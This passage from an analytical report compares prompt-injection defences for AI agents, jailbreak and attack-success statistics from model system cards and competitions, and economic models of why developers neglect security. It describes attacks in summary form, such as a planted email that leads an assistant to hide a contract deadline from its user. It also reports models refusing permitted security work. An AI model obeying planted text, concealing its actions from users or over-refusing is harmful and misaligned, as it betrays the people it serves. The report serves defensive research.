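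The lost tasks are those in which untrusted text has to determine a consequential action. An agent cannot pay a bill from a file if the policy forbids payments to account numbers from files. It cannot invite a colleague to Slack using an address from the colleague's website if the policy classifies websites as untrusted. With its policies on, CaMeL completed only 7 of the 21 Slack tasks.

Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plan can include exceptions, declared in advance, for particular untrusted values, such as the account number on a bill. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing the exception would block the attack but would also prevent the agent from paying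 a real bill. The defence cannot distinguish the real bill from the attacker's replacement, which is the same problem as in the proof about liars and unusual honest users.

Unlimited exceptions let untrusted text control the agent again. One banking task asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. With CaMeL's policy checks off, the planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. This made the task possible, but it also let the attacker choose the tool.

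Tasks are also difficult for CaMeL when the agent cannot know what to do until it has read some data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contain. Completing today's items on a to-do list is not data-independent, since one item may require a phone call and another a payment. CaMeL's program can include alternatives, but the planning model must write them before the agent reads the data.

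Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, each with at least one helpful instruction in the outside text, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The table below shows some of their results, with GPT-4o as the model in every row except the last.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
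|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Marking outside text in the prompt | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT, which checks changes to an initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with three other models, so its perfect security score is uninformative here. Meta-SecAlign looks much better, but Li and colleagues tested it with a fixed attack, and its main weakness is adaptive attacks. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which ruled out one safe way to handle an unexpected step.

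### Whether the gap has shrunk

Several defences from 2026 lose fewer tasks on AgentDojo than CaMeL does. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps sensitive data away from the model and gives it reference numbers and short summaries instead. When the model proposes an action, a policy approves or refuses that exact request, and separate software carries out only approved requests. If an attacker changes the recipient after approval, the software rejects the request.

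*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares the rules from FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, with a new policy based on the origin of data, using the same system for both. *The Same Zero* (2026) tests its own defence and the tool filter on the banking tasks.

| Defence | Completed without attack: undefended / defended | Attack success rate: undefended / defended |
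|---|---|---|
| FIDES policy | 83.7% / 33.2% | 14.1% / 0.6% |
| Data-origin policy | 83.7% / 62.5% | 14.1% / 0.9% |
| SecureClaw | 70.1% / 60.8% | 31.5% / 0.6% |
| Defence in *The Same Zero* (banking only) | 86.6% / 79.7% | 4.3% / 0.5% |
| Tool filter (banking only) | 86.6% / 25.0% | 4.3% / 0.0% |

Agents complete nearly twice as many tasks under the data-origin policy as under the FIDES policy, with almost the same attack success rate, so much of the loss under the FIDES policy came from its particular rules. The best defences in the table lower task completion by seven to nine percentage points, whereas CaMeL's policy checks removed about half of the completed banking tasks. The gap on AgentDojo seems to have shrunk, though the comparison is rough because these studies used different models and attacks. Under attack, SecureClaw completed 56.6% of tasks, compared with 47.2% for the undefended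 agent.

Defenses have made less progress on tasks that require an agent to change its plan. With GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30% of the AgentDyn tasks, while the undefended agent completed 53%. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen face the same difficulty at almost every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL's separation of planning and reading to such agents by having the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Planted text could not add actions, but a fake cookie notice could still make the agent follow the wrong branch of its plan.

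Filters that screen incoming text still discard a lot of harmless material. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard, a filter of this kind, lowered the share of tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

### Losing functions or losing skill

CaMeL does not change the model's parameters, so the model can still do arithmetic, write code and understand a bill as well as before, but the surrounding software blocks it from paying the bill. If the defence had mainly reduced the model's skill, a better model should recover some of the loss. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL's policy checks with two models, and each completed 18 of 48 runs. This is consistent with a limit set by the policy rather than the model, though two models are a small sample.

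Costa and colleagues found that, with policy checks off, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent, even though it still hid untrusted data from its planner. The loss from working with hidden data was therefore small compared with the losses from strict policies.

The distinction is less clear for agents that operate a computer. Planning without seeing the screen is a difficult skill. Plans in the study by Foerster and colleagues averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Stronger planning models did considerably better, so part of that loss may disappear as models improve.

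Removing a function from an agent still lowers its accuracy, because the agent cannot finish tasks that need that function, such as paying a customer's bills. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a different loss, in which secure training makes the model itself less accurate. When only functions are removed, a company can choose which ones to give up, and it can use the same model without restrictions on documents the company trusts. An average such as 37.5% hides this difference, because it makes the agent look unreliable at everything when the policy blocks some tasks and does not affect the others.

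For some functions the trade-off is unavoidable. If an agent must do whatever a document says and an attacker can write the document, no defence can make the agent both obedient and secure. The agent needs information from another source, such as a user who confirms the payee. Asking the user recovers some of the lost accuracy but takes their time and attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users may approve unsafe actions, and that checking an email is much harder through a voice assistant than on a screen.

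The functions at risk are also among the most useful, because people use agents to avoid making every decision themselves. *AutoDojo* sorts tasks by how much the user leaves for the agent to decide. On banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user specified everything, 23.2% when the user left some details open, and 66.7% when the user left the choice of action to the agent.

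## Records of deployed models

Researchers can test the same model with and without a defence in a laboratory, but commercial models rarely allow such a clean comparison. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data, safety training and safeguards, and its developer has had longer to study attacks. If it is both more capable and more secure, the two improvements may be unrelated. Developers also don't release a version of each model without its defences, so nobody outside the company can measure how much accuracy the defences took away.

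Such records can still show whether accuracy and security have risen together. If they have, the older model was not at the limit of what is possible. The records below concern prompt injection and jailbreaks, so they provide no evidence about leakage and poisoning, the threats that El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theorems cover.

### Successive models from three developers

Developers publish security results in system cards, which report tests of a new model. The cards are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates for each kind of task, while OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google compared Gemini 3 only with its earlier models.

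Gray Swan, a security company, provides a common yardstick. It runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents through prompt injection, then turns the most widely effective attacks into a benchmark. The 2026 version has about 1,800 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The main score is the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. Both OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 report this score. The table adds two older comparisons, one from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and one from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

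| Developer | Older and newer model | Test | Attack success rate: older / newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 2026 benchmark, 15 attempts | 27.0% / 8.5% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 2026 benchmark, 15 attempts | 6.5% / 1.0% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | Earlier report, 15 attempts | 5.5% / 2.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Attacks from a competition, one attempt | 45% / 16% |

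The newer model was more secure in every pair. OpenAI's pair also has capability scores. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI says Astra also handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had therefore not reached a point where OpenAI could improve one only by worsening the other.

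The size of the improvement is less certain, because people in the competition had attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, and attacks tend to work best on the model they were written for. This can't explain the whole gap, however. The collection contains at most nine attacks per scenario written for any one model, or 369 of 2,679. Even if every attack written for Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on it again, leaving those attacks out would only lower its attack success rate from 45% to about 36%.

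Scores also shift when the benchmark changes. Opus 5's rate was 2.0% in its own system card and 4.8% in Fable 5.1's. Before the second card, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reporting and started testing with its usual filters on.

An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can succeed often when repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. The 63% figure suggests that some scenarios resist repeated attacks while others give way quickly.

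Resistance to one attacker may not carry over to others. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections written by GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and the model became highly resistant to GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 27.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, whose attacks came from people.

### Whether capability predicts security

Comparing many models under the same attacks helps show whether capability itself brings security. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, including at least once against every model. Instructions hidden in outside data worked 27.1%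 of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

More capable models were somewhat harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and much better on benchmarks, but not correspondingly more secure. Two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar capabilities, but attacks on them succeeded at very different rates. Newer models were not consistently more secure than older ones.

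Dziemian and colleagues report on a second competition, with 464 participants and 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a planted email got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so participants did not exhaust the weaknesses of even the most secure one. They could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, information that real attackers often would not have.

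Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so capability would account for only about 10% of the variation in security, and with so few models even that could be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The developer mattered more than capability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were generally the hardest to attack, and among Anthropic's models the larger ones were more secure.

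*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which used language models as the attackers, also found differences between developers. Attackers won 7.9% of contests against a Claude Opus model, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against a Gemini model, with 315 contests per model. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's own tests show that capability can be an unreliable guide to how models rank on security. The next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against four of its 2026 models, with reasoning on and without Anthropic's detectors for planted instructions. Sonnet 5 is the least capable of the four.

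| Model | Coding | Coding, stronger attacker | Operating a computer | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5 did best on three of the four tests, partly because Fable 5.1 did not answer every request itself. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as involving hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the first coding test this happened to 95% of requests, and attacks on the older model succeeded 9.8% of the time. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered against the stronger attacker. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, but it suggests that a defence against misuse made the product more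 vulnerable to prompt injection. This is one of the side effects between defences that Duddu and colleagues describe.

The second column also shows how much measured security depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.9%, compared with 2.7% for the weaker attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Both attackers had practised on those scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, so neither figure estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

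A model's capability rank is therefore a poor predictor of its security rank. Successive models have become more secure mainly where developers have worked on security, which fits the finding that the developer matters more to security than capability does. Gray Swan now holds its competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in their deployed form, which should give a better measure of how secure complete products are.

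### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how much expert time it takes to get past a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. However, finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

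Capability grew quickly over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Measuring how long experts take to break a model's safeguards is more informative than recording only whether they succeed, because it shows that safeguards improved even though all of them could be broken. But the time required increased only for certain models and kinds of harm. Several hours is also a small obstacle for a determined group, especially if it can reuse or share the jailbreak.

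OpenAI found a similar pattern for hacking requests. On a set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The test described in Astra's system card used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. To check that the improvement was not limited to familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose work it had not used in training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against unfamiliar attackers that changed their approach over several messages.

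People also test safeguards after a model's public release, though less systematically. SecurityWeek reported that shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from it on explosives and other dangerous subjects. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that another jailbreak prompted US export controls. The models returned around 1 July 2026 with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Here customers lost access because of weak security rather than a defence.

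### What security has cost users

The most visible drawback is restricted access. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at finding security flaws. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company was selling the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme. The model keeps its skill, but some legitimate users have to wait for approval or do without part of it.

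Users of Fable 5.1 also probably get weaker answers when its filters pass a request to an older model. This mainly affects programmers. In Gray Swan's benchmark, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs went to the older model, compared with under 10% of other runs. All of these runs contained attacks, so the share in ordinary programming is probably much lower.

Even without these filters, models refuse some legitimate security work. Anthropic tested its coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each request ten times.

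| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |

Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and failed on only a third as many permitted ones, so Sonnet 5's extra failures were avoidable. Other comparisons suggest a trade-off. Opus 5 was the most helpful model and the least strict, and Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the earlier Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

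When OpenAI judges an account to be higher-risk, Astra refuses a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence. Most users don't face these extra refusals, but a security tester whom OpenAI flags by mistake would lose help with ordinary work.

Making a web-browsing agent more secure can mean limiting what it can do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends using the company's browser agent in logged-out mode unless a task requires the user's accounts. In this mode, the agent cannot leak the user's inbox, but it also cannot answer an email or buy anything through the user's account. Atlas also asks for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. OpenAI advises against broad requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make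 it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

OpenAI describes agent mode as a trade-off between usefulness and security, writing that it is powerful but "also expands the security threat surface". Astra also pauses for the user's approval before some consequential actions.

### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

In the same December 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to scams, which people keep adapting, and aimed to make attacks more difficult and costly.

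Two weeks earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published a technical argument for much the same conclusion. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type a command of their own and have the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the text separately, as data that the database never runs. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, and training it to favour some parts of the prompt over others only makes an attack less likely to work.

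David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker may control the model and to use ordinary software to limit what it can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool. Under one rule he discusses, a model reading a stranger's text would have only that stranger's permissions, so an assistant that had just opened an outsider's email could no longer send messages from the user's account. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". CaMeL's policies also reduce what agents can do.

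Some people became more optimistic about prompt injection in July 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison 2026). The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browser agents, since no attack had succeeded in 129 test scenarios.

In September, Anthropic reported tests with more mixed results. Across 110 browsing scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 without extra safeguards succeeded 2.1% of the time. With the company's strongest safeguards, which check both what the agent reads and what it tries to do, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5.1. But Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models or their safeguards.

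When the stronger attacker targeted coding agents, detectors for planted instructions reduced its success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this stress test much harsher than real conditions, but the result is consistent with what OpenAI and David C wrote in December, that developers can make prompt injection rarer without ruling it out.

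## Economic models of neglected security

Some defences, such as the latest version of Anthropic's classifiers, now reduce attacks with little loss of accuracy. But developers still have to want these defences, and according to the funding claim, they will spend their money on accuracy instead. Economists have described several ways a market can neglect security even when security does not reduce accuracy.

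### Who bears the damage

Weak security creates an externality when it harms people other than those responsible for it. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives the example of cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

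Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's point that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly pay $1 to stop hijackers from using those computers to flood Amazon's website with traffic. *Information Security Economics* likens an insecure computer on the internet to a coal fire, whose owner does not pay for the pollution.

Suppose a developer has $20 million to divide between accuracy and security. Each million spent on accuracy brings in $3 million of revenue. If the developer spends nothing on security, attacks will do $80 million of damage on average, and each million spent on security halves the expected damage. The numbers are invented, and the table is in millions of dollars.

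| Security spending | Revenue | Expected damage | Revenue minus a tenth of the damage | Revenue minus all of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | 52 | −20 |
| 1 | 57 | 40 | 53 | 17 |
| 2 | 54 | 20 | 52 | 34 |
| 3 | 51 | 10 | 50 | 41 |
| 4 | 48 | 5 | 47.5 | 43 |
| 5 | 45 | 2.5 | 44.75 | 42.5 |

A developer that bears a tenth of the damage does best by spending $1 million on security and $19 million on accuracy. If it bears all of the damage, it does best by spending $4 million on security and $16 million on accuracy.

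If the developer bears a share h of the damage, it should move another million to security as long as

h × (damage prevented) > $3 million

The second million dollars spent on security prevents $20 million of damage. Because the developer bears only a tenth of the damage (h = 0.1), this saves it $2 million, less than the $3 million of revenue it would give up. By spending $1 million instead of $4 million, the developer gains $5.5 million, while everyone else's expected losses rise by $31.5 million.

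Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that such models assume developers choose safety measures by how much safety each one provides for its cost, which real developers may not do.

### Buyers who cannot see security

Customers who expect to suffer from attacks could pay less for an insecure model, but only if they can tell which models are insecure. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars to explain what happens when they can't. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, called lemons, are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either would pay $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000.

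Like the seller of a good used car, a developer that spends extra on security has trouble proving the quality to buyers. Buyers can look up a model's benchmark scores, but they can't easily check how well it resists attacks. Published attack success rates are of limited help because they depend so much on the attacker.

Even large companies struggle to compare models, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Developers write the model cards they publish with new models mainly for technical readers, so a company choosing between two AI applications can hardly use them to work out which is riskier for its purposes.

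### The advantage of being first

Anderson finds another cause of neglected security in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Customers find it hard to switch, and other companies write software for whichever product is most popular, so an early entrant can dominate the market. In such a market it is rational for a company to decide that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security can also put off the outside programmers the company needs to attract.

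Suppose the most accurate model in the budget example also wins contracts from its rivals, so that each million spent on accuracy brings in $6 million instead of $3 million. A developer that bears a tenth of the damage now spends nothing on security, and one that bears all of it spends $3 million instead of $4 million. The extra revenue comes from rivals, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the shift towards accuracy.

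Whether AI rewards early entrants in this way is less clear. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons to think it does: early users supply data that improve the model, a good model helps its developer build the next one, and customers who have adapted an assistant to their work are reluctant to switch. But an essay in Lawfare argues that rivals quickly copy AI advances and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover stay dominant.

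Delay can hurt a developer even if no developer stays dominant. CNAS expects the best model at any time to be surpassed within a few months. If a developer's lead would last six months, an extra month of security testing uses up a sixth of it.

Competition can also make developers wait. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms choose between releasing a product now and testing it first. A large first-mover advantage can push both to release too early. But if their technologies are similar and testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to find out whether the product is safe, and too few firms release it.

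### One weak supplier

A company's security also depends on other companies. Suppose two suppliers hold the same customer records for a bank, and a leak from either would do the same damage. If the first supplier never leaks, the second can lower the bank's risk by 10 percentage points if it cuts its own chance of a leak from 20% to 10%. If the first supplier has a 40% chance of leaking, the same improvement lowers the bank's risk by only 6 points, from 52% to 46%. One supplier's neglect therefore gives the other less reason to be careful.

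In *Who Pays?*, Surnow (2026) mentions a 2020 attack that spread through software made by SolarWinds, which escaped liability. AI could create similar problems because many applications run on a few models. Choi and colleagues warn that a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt banks, hospitals and government agencies at once.

### A race decided by the winner's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first developer to finish is rewarded but a failure harms everyone. Safety in this model and its successors covers accidents as well as attacks, but the reasoning applies to security whenever one developer's failure also harms the others.

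In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels have no effect. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

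Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so it gains xse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which loses it x/n. The gain and loss are equal when

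s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. The next table gives the probability of disaster for sample values, calculated from the formulas for the three levels of knowledge that Armstrong and colleagues consider.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
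| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. So does a wider range of capability, because skimping on safety is then less likely to change who wins. More teams usually raise the risk, since each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being unsafe. But when teams know only their own capability, more teams can lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

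In the model, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, so a close race is dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is high only when every team's capability is low. Which of these two conditions is safer depends on e and μ, as the last two rows of the table show.

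### Luck and restraint

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are their scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

When m is 0, scores don't affect who wins the race. When m is very large, the higher score almost always wins. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless m is high, so much of the supposed danger of making capabilities public comes from assuming that small leads decide the race.

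Information also helps when developers can respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the firms keep pace with the threshold without government enforcement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

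*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, which suggests that trailing competitors are the greater concern. The paper also calculates when safe play is stable, using p for the chance that a player who always chooses the unsafe option loses everything.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
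|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

Unsafe play is the better choice when p is below 51.5% if the rival plays safe, and when p is below 92.1% if the rival plays unsafe. Between these values, each player does best by copying the other. A large private risk may therefore fail to stop a race that has already begun.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI companies warn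 about the technology and ask for regulation but keep building it.

### When better safety speeds up the race

When defences become cheaper, developers may respond to the safer technology by going faster, which uses up some of the safety benefit. This effect is called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model in which it can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But a developer that already gets as much performance as it practically can has no room to speed up, so better safety always lowers the risk. A small improvement may therefore help most where developers were careless to begin with.

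*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates a smaller effect. In its model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because labs speed up in response, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements in safety research that Gan tried, this speedup cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

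Fudenberg and Koh find, more hopefully, that faster progress in safety favours restraint. In their model, firms that stay at the safety threshold face no risk, so a faster-rising threshold lets careful firms grow faster too. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety knowledge makes rushing less dangerous. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, very fast safety progress does not remove the racing equilibrium.

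Gan also measures how much of the racing comes from each cause. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the industry's total hazard (roughly the probability of catastrophe, when that is small) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = ½, the total is about 8.3%. Under a common rule for all three labs, the delay would be worth accepting for 0.25%, because the rule takes into account the harm to every lab and cannot change who wins. The table shows the effect on the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists.

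| Situation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| Each lab bears all the risk its own research adds, but the prize remains | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 12% |
| One rule sets the speed of all three labs | 6% |

These results are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose κ so that the labs would race at the speed in that scenario. The importance of the prize is therefore partly built into the model. The order of the results is more informative than the percentages. Making labs responsible for their own risks helps a lot, but they still race for the prize.

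A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when one lab credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

### Neglect with and without a trade-off

The budget example can separate the two halves of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' claim. So far, security spending has used up money but has not otherwise reduced accuracy. Now suppose that each million dollars spent on security also makes the model less accurate, which costs the developer another $1.5 million in revenue. The table gives the developer's best security spending in each case.

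| | Developer bears a tenth of the damage | Buyers, insurers, courts or regulators make the developer bear all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Security only takes money | $1 million | $4 million |
| Security also reduces accuracy | Nothing | $4 million |

The accuracy-loss claim is about which row describes AI, and the funding claim is about which column. In the top-left cell, the developer neglects security even though a bigger budget could pay for both security and accuracy. The careless British banks were in a similar position, since cash machines could both work well and resist fraud. In the bottom-right cell, the developer pays for security even though it reduces accuracy, much as a bank that must refund stolen money might accept an agent that cannot pay some bills.

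A trade-off between security and accuracy still makes neglect worse when the developer bears little of the damage, and a severe trade-off can keep a product off the market when the developer bears all of it. If each $1 million spent on security lost $8 million of extra revenue instead of $1.5 million, a fully liable developer could not earn back its $20 million budget at any level of security, so it would do better not to sell the model.

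### Whether security sells

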